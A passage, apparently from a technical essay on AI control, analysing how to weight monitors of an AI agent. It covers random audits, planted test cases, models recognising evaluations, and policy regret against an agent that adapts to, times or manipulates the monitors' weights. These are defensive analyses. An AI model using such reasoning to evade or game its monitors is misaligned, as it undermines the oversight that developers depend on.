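H can't have a miss on record, because only H's flags create records. Under exponential weights with a learning rate of 0.1 and a loss of 1 per miss, and ignoring false alarms, L's ten recorded misses would halve its weight from 0.40 to 0.20. The overlap estimate also fails, because 30 × 20 / 20 gives a total of 30, which makes H's recall look perfect. If the developer treats unreviewed activity as acceptable, L's other 40 catches count as false alarms. A minimum weight wouldn't let L trigger a review either.

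False alarms count against H more than L, because reviewers see all of H's false alarms but only the ones from L that H also raised. If H raises enough false alarms, its weight drops below 0.5. L's flags then trigger the reviews, and L becomes the monitor whose misses can't be recorded.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) formally models such loops as an urn of red and black balls, with one color for each of two areas. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol the area of that color and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same color. The same mathematics describes a reviewer who chooses which of two monitors' flags to read, with probability proportional to each monitor's confirmed catches so far.

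If the two areas have equal crime rates, the long-run split of patrols depends on chance and the starting counts. With one ball of each color at the start, every split from 0% to 100% is equally likely. If a patrol finds crime 10% of the time in one area and 11% in the other, the share of patrols going to the second area approaches 100%. Likewise, if two monitors had precisions of 10% and 11%, the reviewer would end up reading almost nothing from the first. In this model, the loop starts without anyone trying to mislead the police.

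Crimes that residents report weaken the feedback loop because they don't depend on where the police go. If these reports reflect the true crime rates and count as much as crimes police discover, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the second area 53.6% of patrols, close to its 52.4% share of crime. Staff reports and later incidents could weaken the loop in the same way for monitors, but they are scarce.

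Ensign and colleagues also correct the data on crimes that patrols discover. If 90% of patrols go to one area, their method discards 90% of the crimes found there and only 10% of those found in the other area. In simulations based on drug crime in Oakland, the uncorrected urn eventually sent every patrol to the busier of two districts, although only 56.7% of the crime occurred there. The corrected urn settled near the right share. On average, discarding crimes this way has the same effect as dividing by the probability of a patrol, just as Raman and colleagues' algorithm divides losses by p. Both corrections work only if every case has some chance of producing a label. The 40 cases that only L catches have no such chance unless the developer also reviews some activity at random.

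## Random audits and planted test cases

A random audit gives every piece of activity a known chance of review, including activity that all the monitors passed. In the example of monitors H and L, only H's flags led to reviews, so H's recall looked perfect and L's looked like 67%. Suppose the developer also audits a random 10% of the activity that H passed. H passed 70 of the 100 cases of misbehavior, so the audits should find about seven of them, four that L flagged and three that neither monitor did. Each case found this way counts as ten, because it had a one in ten chance of being audited. This gives an estimated 70 misses for H and 40 for L (the ten cases that H flagged and L missed, plus 3 × 10), which match the true recalls of 30% and 60%.

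Those figures are averages over many possible draws. The number of cases the audits find has a standard deviation of about 2.5. Finding 2.5 more than seven would lower H's estimated recall to 24%, and finding 2.5 fewer would raise it to 40%.

### Dividing by the audit probability

Random audits allow the same correction that Raman and colleagues' algorithm applies to flags. If a developer audits a piece of activity with probability q, and a monitor's loss on it is ℓ, the inverse-probability estimate of that loss is ℓ/q after an audit and zero otherwise. The estimate's average is q × (ℓ/q) = ℓ. The probability can differ from case to case, as long as the developer knows it and it is never zero.

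The draw must also be unpredictable. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, show that the estimate stays unbiased even if the environment chooses each outcome after seeing every earlier audit. An agent could therefore know the audit rate and the full audit history without biasing the estimate, provided it can't tell whether the next action will be audited.

Rarer audits make the estimate noisier. *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (Alon, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2015) gives the average of the squared estimate as ℓ²/q, so the estimate's variance is ℓ²(1 − q)/q. The table shows the effect for a monitor that makes 200 errors in 10,000 actions.

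| Audit probability | Expected audits | Errors found on average | Each error counts as | Standard deviation of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 200 | 1 | 0 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 20 | 10 | 42 |
| 1% | 100 | 2 | 100 | 141 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.2 | 1,000 | 447 |

The estimate in the last row is correct on average, but each individual estimate is far from the true value because it is either zero (82% of the time) or at least 1,000.

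### What a limited number of labels buys

In label-efficient prediction, a problem that Helmbold and Panizza proposed in 1997, the learner decides in each round whether to buy the label. With a budget of about n labels over T rounds, the standard rule works as follows:

1. Act on the current weights.
2. Audit the activity with probability q = n/T.
3. After an audit, divide each monitor's loss by q and update the exponential weights.
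4. Without an audit, leave the weights alone.

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove that the expected regret for K monitors over T rounds with n labels is at most T√(2 ln K / n). With a million rounds, 10,000 labels and ten monitors, that is about 21,460. Audibert and Bubeck (2010), in *Regret Bounds and Minimax Policies under Partial Monitoring*, halve this bound to T√(ln K / (2n)), or about 10,730, by using a sharper inequality and doubling the learning rate. If the developer labels every round, so that n = T, the tighter bound becomes √((T/2) ln K), which is the bound for exponential weights with full labels.

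If all million rounds were labeled, the regret bound would be 1,073. Labeling only 1% of them makes the bound ten times as large. Regret per round is then at most 0.0107, the same as for 10,000 fully labeled rounds, so in effect the rule learns from 10,000 cases and applies the result to a million.

The audit budget in these bounds holds only on average, although the actual number of audits would rarely differ from 10,000 by more than about 200. Under a strict cap, Audibert and Bubeck prove a much looser bound of about 105,000. That bound also covers a harder comparison, with the monitor that did best on the actual record rather than the one that is best on average.

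*Minimizing regret with label-efficient prediction* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz, 2005) gives upper and lower bounds on regret that grow at the same rate, so better algorithms can't improve that rate. For two monitors, one that always flags and one that never does, no rule that uses 10,000 labels can guarantee a regret below 1,400 over a million rounds. The upper bound is about 5,890.

On easier data, a developer can use fewer labels by choosing when to request them. *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (Castro, Hellström and van Erven, 2023) describes a method that requests labels mainly when the weighted experts disagree, and keeps the worst-case guarantee. In the paper's simulations, regret was only slightly higher than with every label, and the number of labels grew more slowly than the number of rounds. This works because a case on which all the monitors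 agree can't change their ranking. However, a developer who chose audits this way would rarely check misbehavior that every monitor passes.

These bounds leave out the loss from the audits themselves. Alon and colleagues discuss a version in which each label adds a full unit of loss, as much as an error. Requesting n labels then adds n to a regret of up to T√(ln K / (2n)). For ten monitors and a million rounds, the total is smallest at about 6,600 labels, where it is about 19,800. If a review adds only a hundredth as much loss as an error, the best number of labels rises to about 142,000 and the total falls to about 4,270. The smallest total grows like T^(2/3), so eight times as many rounds make it four times as large, and Alon and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better apart from logarithmic factors. Apple tasting allows slower growth, like √T, because the learner gets many of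 its labels from flags it would have raised anyway.

### When misbehavior is one in a million

Suppose ten million trajectories include ten cases of misbehavior, and the monitors pass all ten. Auditing a random 1% would mean 100,000 reviews, or about 8,300 hours at five minutes each. On average, the audit would find 0.1 cases, and the chance of finding any would be under 10%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the developer would have to audit 26% of the trajectories, or about 2.6 million.

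The developer could instead audit more of the activity that the monitors found somewhat suspicious. If four of the ten cases are among the 100,000 trajectories with the highest scores, spending half of the audits there would find two of the four on average. The other 50,000 audits would find about 0.03 cases on average out of the remaining six, and each case found this way would count as 198 in the estimate of total misses. That estimate would still depend mostly on misbehavior that no monitor finds suspicious.

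Random audits that find no misbehavior limit how common it can be. If 100,000 audited trajectories turn up none, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3 in 100,000, or 300 in ten million. But clean audits can't measure a monitor's recall, however many there are, because estimating recall requires cases of misbehavior.

### Planted test cases

Alternatively, a developer can write or collect known examples of misbehavior, insert them among the records that the monitors read, and count how many each monitor flags.

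If a monitor catches all of 300 planted cases, its miss rate on such cases is below 1% with 95% confidence, since a monitor with a 1% miss rate would catch all 300 only 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). One miss in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%. Showing a miss rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases without a miss.

The limit applies only to the kinds of cases the developer planted, and 300 variations on one script are closer to one test than to 300. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of misbehavior that resembles the planted cases and 20% of the rest. Its overall recall is 91% if nine-tenths of actual misbehavior resembles the planted cases, but about 60% if only half does.

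Planted cases also can't show how common real misbehavior is, and a weighting rule needs that figure to compare misses with false alarms. Suppose a sensitive monitor misses 2% of planted cases and raises 100 false alarms per 10,000 actions, while a quiet one misses 30% and raises ten. If a miss counts 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, the sensitive monitor is better only when there are more than 0.32 cases of misbehavior per 10,000 actions. The clean audit above puts the rate below 0.30, so the quiet monitor would be slightly better. This choice requires both the miss rates from the planted cases and the audit's limit on the rate of misbehavior, which holds only if the auditors can recognize misbehavior.

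### Artificial threats in airport X-rays

Airport security has used planted test cases on a large scale. Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, then tells the screener that the threat was artificial. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that many airports, under EU rules, stop screeners from working if they detect too few of these images. The screeners must retrain and pass a test before they return, much like a retired monitor that must perform well enough to be reinstated.

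The researchers asked 51 professional screeners at a European airport to judge how realistic 600 of these images looked. At least 12 screeners rated each image. The researchers had deliberately included extra missed images. After correcting for this, 24% of images showed a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe, and 26% showed an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. In all, 34% had at least one of the two problems. The figure was 65% for threats placed among loose items in a tray and 8% for those inside bags.

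Screeners at that airport detected 88% of the artificial threats, but Riz à Porta and colleagues think this probably overstates how many real ones they would catch. The unrealistic images alone can't explain a large gap, because even if screeners caught all of them, they must have caught at least 82% of the realistic ones to average 88%. Real threats could still be harder to detect than any image in the library. The scores seem more reliable for comparing screeners, since those who do better on the artificial images also do better on a separate certification test. A weighting rule mostly needs such comparisons, though the same relationship might not hold for monitors.

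Tests also lose value when the people taking them know what is coming. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by US government auditors at GAO, examined covert tests in which people carried prohibited items through airport checkpoints. Local staff of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) normally ran these tests. When TSA had an outside contractor run the same kind of test at 40 airports in 2015, screeners did worse than they had in the local tests. TSA officials suspected that local tests were not staying secret, and staff at seven of the ten airports that GAO contacted reported trouble finding people whom the screeners wouldn't recognize. Leaked tests are the likely explanation, but TSA was still investigating the cause.

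Nearly 14% of airports reported no threat-image results in fiscal year 2013. TSA said this was because incompatible software had forced it to switch the feature off on some new machines, and because staff had to upload results from older machines by hand.

Like baggage screeners, people who review AI activity have difficulty because they rarely see what they are looking for. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in at most a tenth of images. If auditors missed 40% of misbehavior, the clean audit above would show only that the rate of misbehavior was below 0.5 per 10,000, and it would no longer be evidence for the quiet monitor.

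Planted cases may help reviewers stay alert, but perhaps only to what the developer plants. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for rare letters among similar shapes. In one experiment with 102 students, adding 50 planted trials with feedback to 250 ordinary ones raised detection in the ordinary trials without a measurable rise in false alarms. In another, 160 students searched for T and O. When every planted trial contained the same letter, they got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested that this was because students looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted most often, but didn't search more of the display.

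Results elsewhere are mixed. *Individual differences* describes seven remedies tested earlier. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserting known cases did not improve detection over having two people screen every image.

### How well models recognize tests

A monitor that recognizes a planted case as artificial may flag it for that reason. Suppose a monitor classifies 80% of planted cases and 20% of real misbehavior as tests. It flags 99% of the cases it classifies as tests and 60% of the rest. Its recall would be 91% on planted cases but 68% on real misbehavior.

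Some tests give the monitored agent an opportunity to misbehave. If the agent recognizes such a test, it may behave well, and the monitors then have nothing to catch. This problem doesn't arise when the developer writes the misbehavior into the record, because the agent plays no part in the test.

Recent language models can often tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. After each transcript, it asked up to five questions about where the transcript came from, chosen to bring out each model's best performance. It reports AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real transcript. Guessing gives 0.5. The models scored from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from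 each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did best in its family, so later models probably do better still. The imaginary monitor above, which correctly classifies 80% of each kind, corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.88.

Li and colleagues also summarize earlier measurements. In 2025, Needham and colleagues tested how well nine models could tell tests from real use on 1,000 transcripts, and found an AUROC of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents using tools. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in training and 80% by the end. These figures are lower limits on how often it recognized a test, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, could read this distinction from a model's internal states, although the model had not been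 trained to make it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found such a distinction in all six open-weight models it examined.

These results don't directly measure how many planted cases a monitor would recognize. A model probably notices more when asked whether a transcript is a test than it would unprompted, although Li and colleagues point out that nobody has checked whether models answer honestly. Most of the study's test transcripts came from chat-style benchmarks, many of them short question-and-answer tasks, which look less like ordinary work than a single altered action in a company's own logs would. Writing style also affected the scores. Which model wrote a real transcript explained 11% of the variation in how test-like it seemed, and all the models rated transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most realistic.

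One way to address the problem is to build tests from real traffic. Researchers at OpenAI proposed removing the last response from a real conversation and having another model write a new one. Li and colleagues tried this with up to nine messages removed, and the differences in style remained. A developer should therefore probably have the monitored agent's own model write the planted cases, so that their style doesn't reveal that they are tests.

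Developers can also measure how recognizable each planted case is and drop the obvious ones, much as TSA replaces threat images that nearly every screener detects. Several studies have found that suppressing a model's internal signal for "this is a test" changes how it behaves on safety tests. Developers with access to a monitor's internal states could run it on the same planted cases with and without that signal. The difference in recall could show how much of it comes from recognizing tests, although suppressing the signal might impair the monitor in other ways.

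None of this helps with misbehavior that the test writers never imagined. Real incidents are the best source of such cases, but there are few of them. If a monitor caught all four incidents that Anthropic found in its security tests, and the four were a random sample of such incidents, its miss rate on that kind of misbehavior could still be as high as 53% at 95% confidence.

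## Regret against an agent that reacts to the weights

Even a complete set of correct labels describes only what the agent did under the weights it faced, and the agent might have behaved differently under other weights. Learning theorists call an environment oblivious if its events don't depend on the learner's earlier decisions, and adaptive if they do. Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013), in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries*, give the example of a small investor, for whom the stock market is oblivious because the investor's trades don't measurably affect it. The market is adaptive for an investor whose trades move prices.

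An AI agent can make the record adaptive without planning to. When a flag blocks an action, the agent may try another route, like the OpenAI agent that kept trying to get around a denied permission. The agent's next actions then depend on which monitor had enough weight to block the first attempt.

### Zero regret with preventable harm

Suppose a developer has a strict monitor and a lenient one, and lets the lenient one make every decision for 100 rounds. In round 1, the agent requests write access to a shared server. The request breaks no rule, so its label is "acceptable". The strict monitor flags it, but the lenient one passes it, so the agent gets access. Over the next 99 rounds, the agent makes ten harmful changes that look like routine maintenance, and both monitors pass all ten. Each error has a loss of 1.

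| | Lenient monitor | Strict monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the recorded events | 10 | 11 |
| Loss if it had been in charge from the start | 10 | 1 |

On the recorded events, the strict monitor has ten misses and a false alarm. The ensemble's loss is 10, the same as the lenient monitor's, so the ensemble's regret is zero. But if the strict monitor's verdicts had been applied, the request would have been blocked, the agent would have carried on with its ordinary work, and the total loss would have been one false alarm.

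Better labels would barely help. If a reviewer who knew about the later harm relabeled the request as misbehavior, the recorded losses would become 11 for the lenient monitor and 10 for the strict one. The ensemble's regret would rise to only 1, although putting the strict monitor in charge would have avoided the entire loss of 11.

Ordinary regret is misleading here because it evaluates the strict monitor on a history that the lenient one produced. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, describe the opponent as reacting to the learner's actual choices while the learner secretly makes different ones. They point out that a learner can even achieve low regret by making the alternatives look bad. If it keeps making a choice after which every option has a loss of 1, its regret stops growing even though it incurs that loss every round.

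Freund and Schapire's guarantee still holds against an adaptive opponent, but the developer can't use it to work out how much harm a different choice would have prevented.

### Policy regret

Arora and colleagues propose policy regret instead. Let xₜ be the monitor in charge in round t, and let fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) be the loss in that round, which may depend on every choice so far. The two kinds of regret are

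Ordinary regret = Σₜ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − min over y of Σₜ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y)

Policy regret = Σₜ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − min over y of Σₜ fₜ(y, …, y)

Ordinary regret replaces only the current choice with y and keeps the history before it, while policy regret replaces every earlier choice with y as well. Policy regret is the ensemble's total loss minus the total loss it would have had by making the best fixed choice throughout, given how the agent would have reacted. In the server example, policy regret is 10 − 1 = 9. In an oblivious environment, earlier choices don't affect later losses, so the two kinds of regret are equal.

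A developer can't calculate policy regret from the record alone, because it depends on losses in histories that never happened. Any guarantee therefore needs an assumption about how the agent reacts.

### An opponent that never forgets the first move

Arora and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee low policy regret against every adaptive opponent. The proof takes any learner and picks a monitor y that the learner puts in charge in round 1 with some probability p above zero. The opponent then behaves as follows:

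1. In round 1, every monitor has a loss of 0.
2. From round 2 on, every monitor has a loss of 1 if the learner started with y, and 0 if it started with any other monitor.

The learner's expected loss is p(T − 1), but always using a monitor other than y would have given zero loss, so policy regret grows linearly with T. If the learner starts with ten equally weighted monitors, p is 0.1, and policy regret over a million rounds is about 100,000. Ordinary regret is zero, because all the monitors have the same loss in every round.

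No weighting rule can avoid this by learning, because the decisive choice comes before there is any evidence. Real agents are unlikely to be this extreme, but the server example is similar, since one early decision determined whether any harm was possible later.

The paper also describes an opponent that copies the calculations of Exp3, a version of exponential weights for bandit problems. The opponent sets each option's loss equal to the probability that Exp3 will choose it. The probabilities drift toward equality, so with ten options Exp3 keeps losing about 0.1 per round. If a learner always chose the same option, its loss per round would shrink toward zero. The corresponding agent would misbehave mostly in ways that the developer's currently most trusted monitor misses.

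### Holding each choice for a batch of rounds

Low policy regret is possible if the opponent's memory is bounded. An opponent has memory m if the loss in each round depends only on the learner's current choice and the m choices before it. Arora and colleagues show how to adapt an ordinary weighting rule to such an opponent:

1. Divide the record into batches of τ rounds, where τ is larger than m.
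2. At the start of each batch, draw one monitor at random, with the weights as probabilities, and leave it in charge for the whole batch.
3. At the end of the batch, update the weights once, using average losses over the batch.

After the first m rounds of a batch, the opponent remembers only the monitor now in charge. It therefore behaves as if that monitor had always been in charge, which is the comparison that policy regret requires. If the original rule has regret of at most R(J) over J rounds, the batched version satisfies

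Policy regret ≤ τ × R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

The first term is the regret from making only T/τ choices, each lasting τ rounds. The second allows for the m rounds at the start of each batch when the opponent may still be reacting to an earlier monitor. The third covers an unfinished batch at the end.

For exponential weights, R(J) is √((J/2) ln K), so the first term becomes √(τ(T/2) ln K). The table shows the bound for a million rounds, ten monitors and a memory of 100 rounds.

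| Batch length | Fewer choices | Reactions to an earlier monitor | Unfinished batch | Total bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 15,200 | 500,000 | 200 | 515,400 |
| 1,000 | 33,900 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 134,900 |
| 3,060 | 59,400 | 32,700 | 3,060 | 95,100 |
| 10,000 | 107,300 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 127,300 |

The best batch length is about 3,060 rounds, so the rule makes only about 327 choices in a million rounds. At the rate of 1,400 trajectories per half hour estimated earlier for OpenAI, each choice would last just over an hour. If the rule draws a poor monitor, the developer has to keep using it for the whole batch, because switching early would restart the agent's reaction.

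The bound of 95,100 is nearly 90 times the ordinary bound of 1,073 and equals about 0.095 per round. Both bounds are too loose to show whether the ensemble catches rare misbehavior.

Even 95,100 is optimistic, because exponential weights requires the loss each monitor would have had if it had been in charge for the whole batch. Running all ten monitors on the same activity doesn't provide those losses. For example, the strict monitor's recorded loss was 11, but its loss would have been 1 if it had been in charge. A learner that uses only the loss of the monitor it chose can run Exp3, for which Arora and colleagues cite a bound of √(7JK ln K). The best batch length is then about 630 rounds, and the policy regret bound is about 478,000, or almost half a unit per round.

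The developer also needs a rough idea of m. Arora and colleagues give a batch length that doesn't depend on m, but for exponential weights in this example that length is about 95 rounds, which is shorter than the agent's memory. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply. A developer who does know m can exclude the first m rounds of each batch from the scores. The remaining losses don't depend on earlier batches, so the weighting rule needs a guarantee only for oblivious environments.

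### Whether a better method exists

Batching gives policy regret that grows like T^(2/3). For a million rounds, that is 10,000 before constants, compared with 1,000 for √T. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that no method can improve on the T^(2/3) rate in general. An opponent that remembers two rounds can force it even when the learner sees every option's current loss. But their lower bound for a million rounds is only about 250, so better methods could still have much smaller constants.

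*Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) confirms that, apart from logarithmic factors, T^(2/3) is the best possible regret rate against bounded-memory opponents when the learner sees only the loss of the option it chose. Its construction gives two options losses that rise and fall together at random, with one always slightly lower. In a game of a million rounds, the gap is 0.01 per round. A learner that stays with one option sees only the shared random movement, so it has to switch to find out which option is better. Each switch gives a noisy comparison, and it takes around 10,000 of them to detect so small a gap. If each switch adds a loss of 1, finding the better option adds about as much loss as never finding it.

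Regret can grow more slowly when the opponent is more predictable. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) achieves √T regret, up to logarithmic factors and problem-dependent constants. Its algorithm learns a model of the environment and of the opponent's reactions. It keeps each policy for a stretch of episodes, discards the first m − 1 of them, and ends the stretch early if the data contradict the model. Without this early stop, the algorithm could keep a badly informed choice of policy for a fixed fraction of all episodes.

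The guarantee assumes that the opponent's reaction rule never changes and that small changes in the learner's policy cause only small changes in the opponent's behavior. An agent that behaved well until a monitor's weight fell below a threshold, and then misbehaved, would violate the second assumption. The algorithm is also impractical for large problems, because it must search all the models that fit the data and plan for each.

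### How long an AI agent's memory lasts

Even if a coding agent starts every session with an empty context, m has to cover every way an earlier choice of monitor can affect later behavior, including in later sessions. After a monitor blocks a command, the agent might rewrite a script or leave a note in a project file, and an agent in a later session might read it. Logs and code comments can carry information in the same way.

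Training can extend this influence across models. If a developer trains the next model on transcripts from the current one, behavior that developed under this month's monitor weights may reappear in a model released next year. If the training also penalizes flagged actions, it adapts the new model to the monitors that had the most weight, even if the agent keeps no memory between sessions.

*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) shows that even an opponent that looks back only one round can preserve old information through its own actions. In the proof, the opponent's first two moves depend on the learner's strategy and opening move. From round 3 on, the opponent repeats its previous move, so the effect of the learner's opening move never fades. With losses scaled between 0 and 1, the learner loses at least 0.125 more per round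 than a suitable fixed strategy would have. Under the 2012 definition of memory, this opponent's memory is unlimited, because the losses always depend on the learner's first choice. For the same reason, a developer can't set m equal to the number of rounds that fit in an agent's context.

Liu and colleagues instead assume that the influence of older events shrinks exponentially as newer ones accumulate. Arora also covers opponents with fading memory. If each new episode reduces the influence of earlier ones by 1%, the effective memory is 100 episodes, and in a record of a million episodes the algorithm discards about 1,450 after every change of policy. If the reduction is 0.1%, it discards about 14,500. Some of an agent's reactions may fade like this, but a note in a shared repository stays readable until someone deletes it.

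The regret bound depends heavily on m, the length of the agent's memory. At OpenAI's estimated rate, a memory of 100 rounds covers about two minutes. If the memory covered a day, or about 67,000 rounds, the best regret bound from batching over a million rounds would be about a million, which would guarantee nothing because the loss can't exceed 1 per round.

A developer could make it more plausible that an agent has a short memory by starting every batch with clean project files, no stored notes and the same version of the model. However, agents often need the results of earlier work, and a new model may react differently from the old one. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, show that even when an opponent has no memory, changes in its behavior from one episode to the next can make the number of episodes needed for learning grow exponentially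 with the number of steps in each episode. The developer would therefore need to start learning the agent's reactions again with each new model.

### When lowering one kind of regret raises the other

Suppose an agent behaves well as long as the ensemble follows the strict monitor. Over 1,000 rounds, the strict monitor raises ten false alarms and the lenient one raises none. The lenient monitor has had no misbehavior to miss, so its recorded loss is zero and the ensemble's ordinary regret is 10. A weighting rule designed to lower this regret will shift weight to the lenient monitor. If the agent then misbehaves 20 times per 1,000 rounds and the lenient monitor misses every case, the ensemble's loss rises from 10 to 20. Keeping the strict monitor would have given a policy regret of zero.

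Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, prove that this conflict can be unavoidable. In their example, a player repeatedly chooses between options 1 and 0:

- If the last two choices were both 1, choosing 1 again pays 0.5 and choosing 0 pays 1.
- After any other history, both options pay nothing.

A player who always chooses 1 earns about 500 over 1,000 rounds. With that history held fixed, choosing 0 would have earned 1 in nearly every round, so ordinary regret is about 500. But a player who actually chose 0 every round would earn almost nothing. No player in this game can have both low ordinary regret and low policy regret.

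*Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* (2019) proves a similar result for classifiers facing people who alter their data in response. In one setting, no sequence of classifiers can have both low ordinary regret and low regret when the comparison accounts for people's reactions. Any sequence that does well on the second measure has an ordinary regret of at least 0.15 per round.

Cooperation can create the same conflict. In Liu and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players each earn 0.6 per round if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator earns 1. Players who minimize ordinary regret end up defecting, and each earns 0.2. Two players who use tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, each earn 0.6. Their ordinary regret is 0.4 per round because it is calculated as if the other player would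 keep cooperating with a defector. If the calculation includes the other player's response, the best alternative gains at most 0.4 in total, by defecting in the final round.

The two kinds of regret don't always conflict. Arora and colleagues show that if both players use stable learning rules with low ordinary regret, each also has low policy regret. A stable rule's behavior depends only slightly on the most recent rounds, and exponential weights qualifies. The result might apply to an agent that adapts gradually through training, but probably not to one that notices a change in monitoring and responds immediately.

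The theorem gives limited reassurance even for a gradual learner, because its comparison changes only the last m choices and keeps the earlier history fixed. An agent might change little within 100 rounds of a switch from the strict monitor to the lenient one, but a great deal over 100,000. With m = 100, the comparison would include almost none of that later change.

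## When manipulating a learning rule pays

An agent that understood the weighting rule could plan its behavior around how the weights will change, as well as react to their current values. Game theorists study this as a repeated game between a learner and an optimizer. In each round, the learner (here, the weighting rule) puts one monitor in charge and the optimizer (the agent) chooses an action. Each receives a payoff that depends on both choices, and the learner's payoff is the negative of its loss. The learner follows a fixed algorithm. The optimizer knows that algorithm and both players' payoffs, and tries to maximize its own total payoff.

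The Stackelberg value, V, is the most the optimizer can earn per round by committing to one fixed strategy, given that the learner responds with whichever choice is best for it against that strategy. The fixed strategy may be random, such as misbehaving in a random 1% of rounds. A learning rule is manipulable if, in some game, an optimizer that changes strategy over time earns more than V per round, by a margin that doesn't shrink as the game gets longer. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, worked out which kinds of rule are manipulable.

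Suppose a strict monitor catches all misbehavior, but its false alarms add 0.01 per round to the developer's loss. A lenient monitor never flags anything, and each miss adds 1 to that loss. The agent gains 1 when it misbehaves undetected and loses 1 when it is caught.

| | Strict monitor in charge | Lenient monitor in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Agent behaves | Developer −0.01, agent 0 | Developer 0, agent 0 |
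| Agent misbehaves | Developer −0.01, agent −1 | Developer −1, agent 1 |

The developer does better with the lenient monitor as long as the agent misbehaves in at most 1% of rounds, so V is 0.01. Over 10,000 rounds, 100 cases of misbehavior get through even though the learner responds perfectly. A rule that nobody can manipulate therefore stops the agent from gaining more through timing, but it doesn't prevent misbehavior.

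Under mild assumptions, the optimizer can get very close to V against any learner with low ordinary regret. In Deng and colleagues' proof, the optimizer plays its best fixed strategy, adjusted slightly so that the response it wants from the learner is strictly better for the learner than any alternative. Each round in which the learner chooses a different response then adds to the learner's regret, so a low-regret learner can do this in only a vanishing share of rounds.

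### When low ordinary regret is enough

If the two payoffs always add up to the same constant, low ordinary regret protects the learner. The optimizer's actions over the whole game average out to some mixed strategy, and a learner with low regret does almost as well as the best single response to that mixture, whatever order the actions came in. Since the optimizer gets only what the learner doesn't, it can't do much better than if it had played the mixture every round against that best response, which would earn it at most V per round. Its total gain above V per round is at most the learner's regret, which is no more than 107 for ten monitors and 10,000 rounds.

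*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) describes two sources of this excess. Over T rounds against a learner with learning rate η, the optimizer can gain on the order of 1/η while the learner is still abandoning bad options, and ηT because the learner reacts late. With the usual learning rate, which is proportional to 1/√T, both gains grow like √T, so the excess per round shrinks to zero as T grows.

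But monitoring need not be constant-sum. The two sides' payoffs in the table sum to −0.01, 0, −1.01 or 0, depending on the cell. A false alarm takes up a reviewer's time but may leave the agent no worse off, because the reviewer clears the action and the agent carries on. Misbehavior that a monitor catches can be bad for both sides.

Research on inspection games has dealt with the same problem. In these games, an inspector with limited resources checks whether someone obeys the rules. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) extends a constant-sum game to one in which a detected violation leaves both players worse off than legal behavior with no inspection. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) discusses models with false alarms and missed violations, and notes that the constant-sum assumption isn't always justified.

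An inspector also does better by committing to a strategy first. In the table, a developer could put the strict monitor in charge at random in slightly more than half of all rounds. The agent would then lose more than it gained from misbehaving, on average, so it would behave. The developer would lose about 0.005 per round to false alarms, half of what it loses when the weighting rule responds to an agent that misbehaves 1% of the time. The developer would need to know the agent's payoffs to find the right share, but not to use a weighting rule.

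Low ordinary regret is also enough if the learner has only two options. In the example, suppose the agent behaves for 4,950 rounds and then misbehaves for 50. The strict monitor's false alarms add up to 50 over the 5,000 rounds, and the lenient monitor's misses reach 50 only in the last round. A rule that follows the lowest total loss therefore leaves the lenient monitor in charge throughout. The agent gets 50 harmful actions through in 5,000 rounds, or 1%, the same rate as if it misbehaved steadily. However, the model just adds up payoffs, and 50 harmful actions in a row might do more damage than 50 scattered ones.

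### A game with three choices

When the learner has three options, the optimizer can gain from timing its choices. Deng and colleagues prove this with an abstract game in which the optimizer chooses Top or Bottom and the learner chooses Left, Mid or Right. The table gives the optimizer's payoff first and uses 0.1 for a payoff that the paper leaves as a small variable.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
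| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

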